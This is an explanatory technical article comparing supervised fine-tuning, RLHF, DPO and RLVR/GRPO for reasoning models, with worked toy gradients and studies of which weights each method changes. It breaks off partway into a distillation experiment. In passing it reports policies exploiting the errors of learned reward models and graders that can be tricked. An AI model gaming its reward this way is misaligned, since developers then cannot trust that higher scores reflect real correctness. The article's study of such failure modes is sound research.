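# Cold-start supervised training, RLHF and reinforcement learning from task feedback: how each changes a reasoning model

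## What are the three methods, and how does each compute a change to the model?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, sometimes thousands of words, before it gives a final answer. Developers make one from a *base model*, which has been trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Further training, called *post-training*, combines three methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has the model produce its own responses and rewards the ones that people would prefer. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) also rewards the model's own responses, but uses a program that checks the answer to determine the reward. Developers call SFT on worked reasoning a *cold start*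 when they use it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI combined SFT and RLHF in 2022 to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the recipe that most later work started from in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, in January 2025. Lambert counts these two as the first models to use RLVR successfully in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) still sorts post-training into three types: SFT, preference tuning or RLHF, and RLVR.

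All three methods slightly change the model's weights to make some responses more likely and others less likely. They differ in where the responses come from and in how strongly the change raises or lowers the probability of each one.

### Basic terms, and a model with three answers

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts to change how the model responds to input. Given a prompt and the text generated so far, the model computes a score called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

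The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. A model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a *policy*, usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer. It is part of the response, so training that makes a response more likely also makes its reasoning more likely, whether or not that reasoning is sound.

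Two measures of success recur in this field. *pass@1* is the chance that one sampled answer is right, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is. Researchers estimate the second by drawing *n* answers and counting the *c* correct ones. Lambert, in *Lecture 5*, gives the standard estimator:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With four answers of which one is correct, pass@2 comes to 1 − 3/6, or one half.

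The last basic quantity is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Swapping them in the formula changes its value, and their order affects how well it protects rare answers.

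A toy example is enough to show all the arithmetic. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and the model has one logit for each. Answer A is correct, with probability 0.2. Answer B is wrong but fluent, with probability 0.7. Answer C is correct but unusual, with probability 0.1. The model's pass@1 is 0.3, and its pass@4 is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76.

### One form of gradient for every method

The *gradient* of a quantity lists, for each weight, the direction and rate of change that would increase the quantity fastest. A training program computes the gradient and moves every weight a small step along it. The learning rate sets the step size.

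DeepSeek's researchers showed in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, that the gradients of the common post-training methods share one form. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a long survey, built their whole comparison on it. Leaving out the averaging over tokens, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,c(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

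Here *x* is a prompt and *y* is a response. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make *y* more likely, and *c* is a number that multiplies it. A positive *c* makes the response more likely, a negative *c* makes it less likely, and a *c* of zero has no effect. Each method must specify where *y* comes from and how to compute *c*. *On-policy* data consists of responses that the model in training has just produced. *Off-policy* data consists of responses from people, other models or a much older version of the same model.

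In the toy model, the direction for an answer raises that answer's logit by one minus its probability and lowers each other answer's logit by that other answer's probability. For C, the direction is (−0.2, −0.7, +0.9) on the logits of A, B and C.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT takes a set *D* of prompts with a given response to each, the *demonstrations*, and minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

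The program feeds the model the prompt and the demonstration up to token *t*, then takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstration's next token. This loss is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows large as the probability approaches 0. The coefficient *c* is 1 for every demonstration, as Wang and colleagues note, so every token counts equally. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct, which somebody already judged when choosing the data. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors made that judgement by writing demonstrations for a training set of about 13,000 prompts.

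If the demonstration is C, the push on the three logits is the direction given above, (−0.2, −0.7, +0.9). A's logit goes down although A is correct, because C is the only text in the calculation. If a careless annotator had supplied B, the push would have been (−0.2, +0.3, −0.1), and training would have reinforced the error in the same way. Using a broader set of demonstrations that includes A, instead of a single demonstration, corrects the decline in A's logit. With equal numbers of A and C, the average push is (+0.3, −0.7, +0.4).

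*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites this gradient in the form of a reinforcement learning gradient. The equivalent reward is zero for every response except the demonstration, whose reward is one divided by the model's current probability of producing it. SFT therefore pulls the model harder towards a demonstration it is less likely to produce. In the toy case, C would get a reward of 10, while A would get only 5 if it were the demonstration.

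If a model would produce each token of a 1,000-token chain of thought with probability 0.9, it would produce the whole chain about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. No practical amount of sampling would produce it, but SFT can begin to teach it from a demonstration in a single step. Developers therefore use SFT when a base model never produces the kind of reasoning they want to reward. For the same reason, SFT can move a model far from its earlier habits.

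### RLHF: a reward model, then PPO

RLHF normally starts with a model that has already been through SFT, and it has two parts. In the first, people compare responses. Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank four to nine responses to one prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. They then trained a *reward model*, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns one number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for a prompt *x* and a response *y*.

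The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers response *y*₁ to *y*₂ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)), where *y*_w is the response the labeller preferred and *y*_l is the other one. Suppose labellers in the toy case tend to favour fluent prose, and the reward model ends up scoring A, B and C at 1, 2 and 0. It then predicts that labellers will prefer B to A 73 per cent of the time and B to C 88 per cent of the time. Adding the same constant to all three scores would not change these predictions, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

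This kind of reward is noisy. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons they had not been trained on 69.6 per cent of the time.

In the second part the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

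The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood after SFT, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy could collapse to a single high-scoring response.

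The coefficient *c* is now the reward compared with what the policy gets on average. In the toy case the average score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 0, or 1.6. Each logit moves by the answer's probability times its score above or below that average, which gives (−0.12, +0.28, −0.16). The wrong answer gains and both correct ones lose. (The KL penalty adds nothing at this point, since the policy has not yet left the reference.)

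This outcome follows entirely from the scores. If we swapped the scores of A and B, so that the labellers rewarded the ordinary correct answer most, the push would become (+0.18, −0.07, −0.11). The same algorithm would then raise the chance of a correct answer, though the probability of C would still fall. RLHF trains the model towards whatever the labellers prefer, and experiments are needed to measure how closely real preferences track correctness.

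The SFT and RLHF pushes can be compared by sign but not by size, because developers choose the learning rate and the scale of the rewards for each.

Real RLHF cannot sum over all possible responses, so it works from samples, and the usual algorithm has been PPO, proximal policy optimisation. Sampling is slow, and PPO therefore takes several small steps on each batch of responses. The danger is that the policy drifts away from the version that produced the batch. PPO tracks the drift through the ratio ρ of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, and maximises

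$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where Â, the *advantage*, estimates how much better the outcome was than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains the clipping as removing the incentive to push the ratio outside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a response with positive advantage that had probability 0.7 stops receiving any push once it reaches 0.84, until fresh samples arrive. The minimum makes the estimate a cautious one, because it ignores gains beyond the band while still counting losses.

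PPO estimates the expected reward with another network, the *value model*, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Training therefore keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward at each token. For the final InstructGPT models, they also mixed in next-token training on the pretraining text to recover performance lost on older benchmarks.

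### DPO: preferences without sampling

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to leave out both the reward model and the sampling. Their method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), starts from a known result about the RLHF objective. The policy that maximises it exactly is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute *Z* for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives *r* = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference of their rewards, *Z* cancels. What remains contains only the policy and the reference, and it can serve directly as a loss. Write $s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid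 x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)\big]$$

Training on a pair makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The push is strongest when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. In a toy example, a labeller prefers B to C, β is 1, and the policy still equals the reference. The push on the logits of A, B and C is then (0, +0.5, −0.5). A's logit does not change because A was not in the pair.

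Methods in this family are called *preference tuning*. Many writers group them with RLHF because both use the same kind of data and, in theory, have the same optimum, but they compute the change to the model differently. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it trains on the current policy's own mistakes only if someone samples and labels them.

### RLVR and GRPO

RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training recipe, introduced the name. Its function returned 10 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, it compared the answer with the known one. For instructions such as a required length or format, it ran a small program for each constraint.

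*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used the same kind of reward for reasoning tasks. The model had to give its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed form so that a rule could check it, and its competition code had to pass a set of test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, was given for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit the errors of such models in long training runs.

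In the toy case, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The average reward is 0.3, and the push is (+0.14, −0.21, +0.07). Both correct answers rise, including the one no demonstrator supplied, but A rises twice as fast as C only because the policy produces it twice as often. A response the policy rarely produces gets little push, whereas in SFT rarity made the pull stronger.

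The algorithm that DeepSeek used is GRPO, *group relative policy optimisation*, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* as a cheaper relative of PPO. It does without the value model. For each question it works as follows:

1. The current policy produces a group of *G* responses. DeepSeek used 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*.
2. The checker gives each response a reward $r_i$.
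3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Every token of response *i* receives the advantage $A_i$, and the weights move according to PPO's clipped formula. The KL penalty, if there is one, enters the loss as a separate term and not as a deduction from the reward.

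In a group of four responses with one correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. One correct answer among sixteen gets +3.87, while each correct answer gets only +1 on a question that the model gets right half the time. The fourth step raises the probability of every token in a correct response, so a false start that the model later repaired is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

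Sampling also makes the push uneven. If the toy policy draws A once and B three times, the group's push on the logits is (+0.43, −0.43, 0). C is also correct, but it gets no push because it was not sampled. C is missing from about 66 per cent of groups of four. These include the roughly 24 per cent of all groups that are four copies of B, where every reward and every advantage is zero, so the question contributes no push. With sixteen responses, C is still missing from 19 per cent of groups, but all-wrong groups are very rare.

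When a problem is so hard that the model solves it only once in thousands of tries, nearly every group of responses is all wrong, and such groups give RLVR no training signal. The same happens when a problem is so easy that nearly every group is all correct. Developers therefore filter out such groups or problems. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. Lambert's lecture lists several 2025 models whose developers selected problems beforehand that the model solved roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the time.

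### Where one method shades into another

The source of the reward and the algorithm that turns rewards into coefficients are separate choices, although RLHF is habitually paired with PPO and RLVR with GRPO. *Tulu 3* used PPO with rewards from checked answers. *DeepSeekMath* first ran GRPO with a learned reward model, though that model's training labels came from checking answers. An experiment that changes both the reward source and the algorithm cannot show which one mattered.

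The names also overlap. Strictly, RLHF is one kind of *reinforcement-learning fine-tuning* (RLFT), and Rafailov and colleagues call its last stage the "RL Fine-Tuning Phase". In discussions of reasoning models, however, RLFT more often means training for success at a task, with RLVR as its main form, and RLHF is treated as a separate method. Wang and colleagues classify DPO as a form of RLHF, but others would not call it reinforcement learning at all, since the model generates nothing during training.

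Many rewards fall between human preference and a program's check. DeepSeek used its own DeepSeek-V3 model to judge the preference pairs behind DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward. The model compared each pair of responses four times, in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference. Other developers give a grading model a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and use its scores as the reward. This resembles RLVR because the reward measures success at a stated task, but the grader is a language model and can make mistakes or be tricked, as a reward model can. In his lecture, Lambert calls the clean split between RLHF and RLVR a teaching device that rarely holds in practice. According to the November 2026 talk, modern training environments rely heavily on such graders wherever an answer can't be checked mechanically.

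### Where each objective leads

The pushes computed so far are first steps. The formula behind DPO gives the destination, and it holds for any reward, verified or learned. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation, which comes down to a balance. At the optimum the reward minus the price of having moved, *r* − β log(π/π_ref), must be the same for every answer, since otherwise the policy could gain by shifting probability from one answer to another. Applied to the toy rewards, the formula gives these policies:

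| Policy | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (correct) | Chance of a correct answer | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| RLVR, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| RLVR, β = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.0001 | 0.33 | above 0.99 | 1.20 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | near 0 | near 1 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.36 |

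With β at 1, the two methods move the policy almost equally far from its starting point, by a KL divergence of 0.12 and 0.11, but one increases correctness and the other reduces it. We therefore can't infer much about what a model has gained from how far it has moved.

Under RLVR, the odds of A against C stay at the base model's 2:1 for every β above zero, because both answers earn the same reward and the exponential multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. At its exact optimum, RLVR moves probability from wrong answers to right ones and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. It cannot give any probability to an answer that had none in the base model.

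Real training may not reach this optimum, because PPO only approximately optimises the objective (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), so the result also depends on the route training takes. The first RLVR update widened the gap between A and C by raising A by 0.14 and C by 0.07. If training followed the same rule in very small steps with no KL penalty, the odds of A against C would climb from 2:1 to about 14:1 by the time B fell to 1 per cent. The average reward would not reveal this shift, since the policy would be right 99 times in 100 at either ratio. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of narrowing to the objective of maximising average reward. On that account, a KL penalty counteracts the narrowing without removing its cause, and its strength has to be tuned.

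Many developers leave the penalty out. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, also trains without it. According to Lambert's lecture, β is usually zero in RLVR on single-turn mathematics problems because a checked answer is thought to be hard to exploit, but the penalty is coming back for long agentic tasks. DeepSeek kept the penalty for R1 but set β at 0.001, against 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only the drift since the last replacement.

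Even a fixed anchor does little to protect rare answers, because the KL penalty averages over what the new policy produces. An answer that the policy has stopped producing drops out of the sum. If the toy policy stops producing C and divides C's probability between A and B in proportion to theirs, the KL divergence is only 0.105. At DeepSeek's β, the penalty is about 0.0001, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the two policies were swapped in the formula, the divergence would be infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a corresponding pattern in language models trained with a standard penalty. The models settled on a few "shortcut" solutions and lost other valid ones, and their performance fell.

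A heavier penalty does not reliably prevent this. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion weights and compared them with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On the planning task PantryPlan, a coefficient of 0.3 kept the answers varied and gave a pass@8 of 0.825, slightly above the 0.797 from rehearsal. On the MathIR task, the same coefficient limited pass@8 to 0.207, while rehearsal reached 0.816. The penalty worked on PantryPlan because the starting policy's answers were already varied there, so staying close to it helped. These results come from one very small model, but they fit the formula, in which the penalty can preserve only what the reference already contains.

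The toy model also simplifies by giving each answer its own logit, whatever the value of β. Changing C's logit therefore changes the probabilities of A and B only because probabilities must add up to one. A real network computes the logits for every token of every response from the same weights, so a training step that makes one solution to one problem more likely also shifts the model's answers to other problems. The formulas for SFT, RLHF and RLVR do not give the size of those shifts.

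## Which weights does each method change, and is the method the cause?

Researchers can measure part of those shifts by comparing a model's weights before and after a stage of training. Developers have published both versions of many open models, so researchers only need to download them and subtract one set of weights from the other. They usually summarize the result as *update sparsity*, the share of weights whose stored value is the same in both versions.

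In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning or preference tuning. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights stayed the same. In three models that had gone through SFT, only 6 to 15 per cent did.

The ten models had little in common except that training left most of their weights unchanged. The unchanged share was 68.5 per cent in DeepSeek's mathematics model, which was trained with GRPO, and 86 per cent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The share was highest with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. It also tended to be higher in larger models. DPO left 81.4 per cent of the weights unchanged in the Tulu 3 model with 8 billion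 weights and 95.2 per cent in the one with 70 billion.

The changed weights were spread through the whole network. Each layer of a language model consists mostly of *weight matrices*, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another, and nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed entries. Only the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale signals between matrices, hardly changed. The changes also had a high *rank*, which is the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts. In the four models tested, the average rank was above 99 per cent of the maximum. This is weaker evidence of a complicated change than it sounds, because a few non-zero entries scattered over every row and column usually give a matrix full rank, even if most of its effect comes from a handful of directions.

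Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the starting model, but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. With DPO, 94 per cent of the weights ended at the same value as in the full run, and with PRIME, a form of RLVR that adds rewards for individual steps, 90.5 per cent did. The design guarantees much of this agreement, because the frozen weights had not changed in the full run either. The test scores are more informative. The PRIME model scored 72.2 per cent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 69.8 per cent after full training, and the DPO model averaged 41.9 over five reasoning tests, against 40.3. Evidently the frozen weights did not need to be trained, although identifying them required running the full training first.

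### What rounding hides

Most training software runs models in *bf16*, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.01 the gap is about 0.00006, so a weight that starts on one value has to move by more than 0.00003 before it rounds to the next. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients so that a weight typically moves by about the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in reinforcement learning, the weight needs about 30 steps in one direction before its bf16 value changes.

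The same arithmetic for other weights and learning rates gives the approximate number of steps, all in one direction, that it takes to change the stored value:

| Learning rate | Weight near 0.001 | Weight near 0.01 | Weight near 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 8 | 61 | 490 |
| 0.000005 | 1 | 6 | 49 |
| 0.00005 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Training programs usually keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights so that small updates add up instead of being rounded away. The published model contains only the rounded values.

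Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, studied single steps of GRPO in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99 per cent of the bf16 values did not change. The median weight in these models had a magnitude between 0.01 and 0.018, so most weights were too large for the small update from one step to change their bf16 value.

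Mukherjee and colleagues followed a PRIME run through its saved versions and described about 70 per cent of the weights as untouched throughout. It now seems more likely that training pushed almost all of these weights, but not far enough in any one direction to change the stored number. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Path Not Taken* by raising the learning rate of an RLVR run, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

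Rounding also affects the count of unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the count missed some real changes. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the unchanged share falls from 80.8 to 52.5 per cent in their PPO model, and from 96 to 71.8 per cent in the KTO model that had the highest share. The share for DeepSeek's mathematics model hardly changes.

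Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance proportional to the size of the weight, so a weight in effect counted as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged, and RLVR left 36 to 92 per cent. The lowest RLVR figures came from a model with 1.5 billion weights that had trained for more than 3,000 steps. The gap between the methods is smaller than in the earlier count but still large. It also appears in two models trained from the same 14-billion-weight base to similar mathematics scores, where SFT left 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged and GRPO left 68.3 per cent.

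### Strong and weak directions in a weight matrix

Counting changed weights doesn't show how much the changes matter, so Zhu and colleagues used the *singular value decomposition*, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a strength called a singular value. The patterns with the largest singular values account for most of the matrix's effect.

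Take a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It has two patterns, with strengths 3 and 1. Three measures describe what training does to it:

- *Spectral drift* is the change in the strengths relative to their original size. If training turns the 3 into 3.3, the drift is 0.3 divided by √(3² + 1²), or about 0.09, and no direction turns.
- *Subspace rotation* is the angle through which the strongest directions turn. If training instead puts 0.1 in each of the two empty corners, the strengths barely change, but the directions turn by about 3 degrees.
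- *Principal weights* are the entries that are largest when the matrix is rebuilt from its strongest patterns alone. Here, with one pattern kept, the principal weight is the 3.

RLVR left the strengths almost unchanged and turned the strongest directions only slightly. SFT changed both much more. Among the weights that RLVR visibly changed, fewer were principal weights and more were close to zero than would be expected by chance.

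Zhu and colleagues explain these patterns with a *three-gate theory*. The first gate is a limit on each step. RLVR reweights responses that the policy already produces, so a single step cannot take the policy far, and PPO-style clipping keeps the step small even without a KL penalty. A small change in the policy then implies a small change ΔW in each matrix:

$$\|\Delta W\|\le\sqrt{2\delta/\mu}$$

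Here δ is the KL divergence the step allows for that matrix, and μ is a lower bound on how sharply the model's output responds to changes in the matrix.

The second gate is the structure that pretraining has left in the matrices. A known theorem limits how far a small change can turn the strongest *k* directions:

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}$$

The denominator is the gap in strength between the last of those directions and the next one. In the small example, a change of size 0.1 and a gap of 2 give a limit of 0.05, or about 3 degrees, which is the angle found above. The size of ΔW also limits how much any singular value can change. On this account, steps end up in the weaker directions, where changes affect the model's behaviour less. The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

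The inequalities behind the second gate hold for any small weight change, whichever method produced it, so an SFT run that changed the weights little enough would also preserve the strengths and directions. Only the first gate is specific to RLVR, and it limits the size of each step but not the total change over thousands of steps.

Bf16 rounding is also a possible, simpler explanation for the shortage of principal weights among the changed ones. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight has to move further before its bf16 value changes. Zhu and colleagues found that the shortage became more pronounced when they excluded principal weights close to zero. Rounding alone would predict this, because the remaining principal weights are the large ones.

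Two of their experiments do more than count changed weights. In one, they ran RLVR while allowing only some of the weights to change. When they trained only the most principal half of the weights, the model moved away from its starting policy most slowly and had worse accuracy. Training only the non-principal and near-zero weights, about 70 per cent of the total, nearly matched a full run.

In the other experiment, Zhu and colleagues altered the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They rotated some matrices in two layers and adjusted the neighbouring ones to cancel the effect. In one of those layers they also reordered the attention heads, which are units that work in parallel. The model still computed the same function, but with different individual weights in those layers. After RLVR, the positions of the changed weights in the two layers matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance,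 while the match in all the other layers stayed high. Since the data, the reward and the model's initial behaviour were the same, the pretrained weights must largely determine where RLVR makes visible changes. But a rotation also makes some weights larger and others smaller, which changes which updates rounding hides, so the experiment can't separate the effect of geometry (the second gate) from that of rounding (the third).

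### Separate runs change the same places in different directions

If the starting model determines where changes appear, separate training runs from that model should change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues found this overlap in five RLVR runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that either had changed. In one typical layer, this ratio was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

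Two RL models can change the same weights in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied *merging*, which combines the weights of two trained models without further training. The paper measured the cosine similarity between the weight changes in pairs of RL models, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was close to 0 in nearly every layer.

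Their counts for one pair of models with 7 billion weights show how both findings can be true. One run changed 14.3 per cent of the weights and the other 23.3 per cent. If the locations were independent, about 3.3 per cent of the weights would have changed in both runs, but 11.5 per cent did. About half of those shared weights moved in opposite directions, as expected by chance.

Merging such models works badly. A simple average of that pair solved 82.4 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, although the two models separately solved 87.3 and 90.8 per cent. An average of two SFT models solved 94.2 per cent, well above either model alone. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the unrelated directions of the RL changes, but this explanation fits another of their pairs less well. In a mathematics model and a coding model trained from the same base, 18.5 per cent of the weights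 had changed in both, and only about a tenth of those had moved in opposite directions. Their average still scored only 15.2 per cent on a coding test, compared with 36.6 per cent for the coding model alone. The similarity measurements also cover only RL pairs, so they do not establish that SFT runs from one base would produce more similar changes.

### Almost nothing is known about RLHF

In these papers, "reinforcement learning" covers RLVR and preference tuning, but hardly any RLHF in the original sense. The preference-trained models in Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison used DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, all of which learn from a fixed set of judged responses. The only model in the comparison trained with plain PPO was Math-Shepherd, whose reward came from a model that checks the steps of mathematics solutions. Zhu and colleagues extended their analysis to "RLHF" by adding one DPO model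 and one SimPO model.

Miahi and Belilovsky cite the 2025 comparison as evidence of sparse updates in "PPO-based RLHF", but the PPO model in that comparison is the one trained on mathematics. No one appears to have published a measurement of update sparsity in a model trained with PPO against a reward model of human preferences. The InstructGPT recipe might leave most weights unchanged, since it also tends to use small learning rates and a KL penalty, but this is a guess. Results from DPO are poor evidence for it because DPO involves no sampling.

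### Is it the method, the data or the learning rate?

Mukherjee and colleagues attributed the unchanged weights to the training data rather than to reinforcement learning itself. Their explanation was that a model has less to change when it trains on text it would already be likely to write. They had one model sample its own answers and used the good ones for SFT, which left 91.2 per cent of the weights unchanged. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7 per cent unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from a GRPO run made almost no difference, with 68.8 per cent unchanged instead of 69.8.

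That contrast used different models and recipes, however, and the learning rate could have differed too. It certainly differed in the main comparison. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, looked up the rates behind the published models. The median was 0.000005 for the three SFT models and 0.0000005 for the nine RL and preference-tuned models whose rate is public. Most of them appear here with the share of weights that stayed the same:

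| Method and model | Learning rate | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Tulu 3 70B | 0.000002 | 6–15% |
| SFT, Tulu 3 8B | 0.000005 | 6–15% |
| SFT, Eurus-2 7B | 0.00002 | 6–15% |
| DPO, Tulu 3 8B | 0.0000005 | 81.4% |
| DPO, Tulu 3 70B | 0.0000005 | 95.2% |
| KTO, Eurus 7B | 0.0000005 | 96.0% |
| PRIME, Eurus-2 7B | 0.0000005 | 77.0% |
| GRPO, DeepSeekMath 7B | 0.000001 | 68.5% |
| PPO, Math-Shepherd 7B | 0.000001 | 80.8% |
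| ORPO, Mistral 7B | 0.000008 | 76.9% |

By the arithmetic above, a weight near 0.01 must move in one direction for about 6 steps to show a change at the median SFT learning rate, and for about 61 steps at the median rate for the other methods. This tenfold difference in learning rate could therefore cause much of the difference in how many weights stay unchanged, even if the method itself had no effect.

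The learning rate can't be the only factor, because ORPO used a higher rate than two of the three SFT models and still left 76.9 per cent of the weights unchanged. The number of steps and the data also differed, so the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

#### A controlled test

To separate them, Piskorz and colleagues used *distillation*, in which a small student model learns to match a stronger teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either the student (on-policy) or the teacher (off-policy) can write the responses on which their probabilities are compared, and everything else can stay the same.

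The main students were Llama models with 1 billion weights, and their teachers had 8 billion. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Piskorz and colleagues ran each combination of settings three times, for 150 steps per run, with a learning rate of 0.00001 or 0.00005. They also varied the order of the two models in the KL divergence. *Forward KL* averages over the tokens that the teacher favours, and *reverse KL* over those that the student favours.

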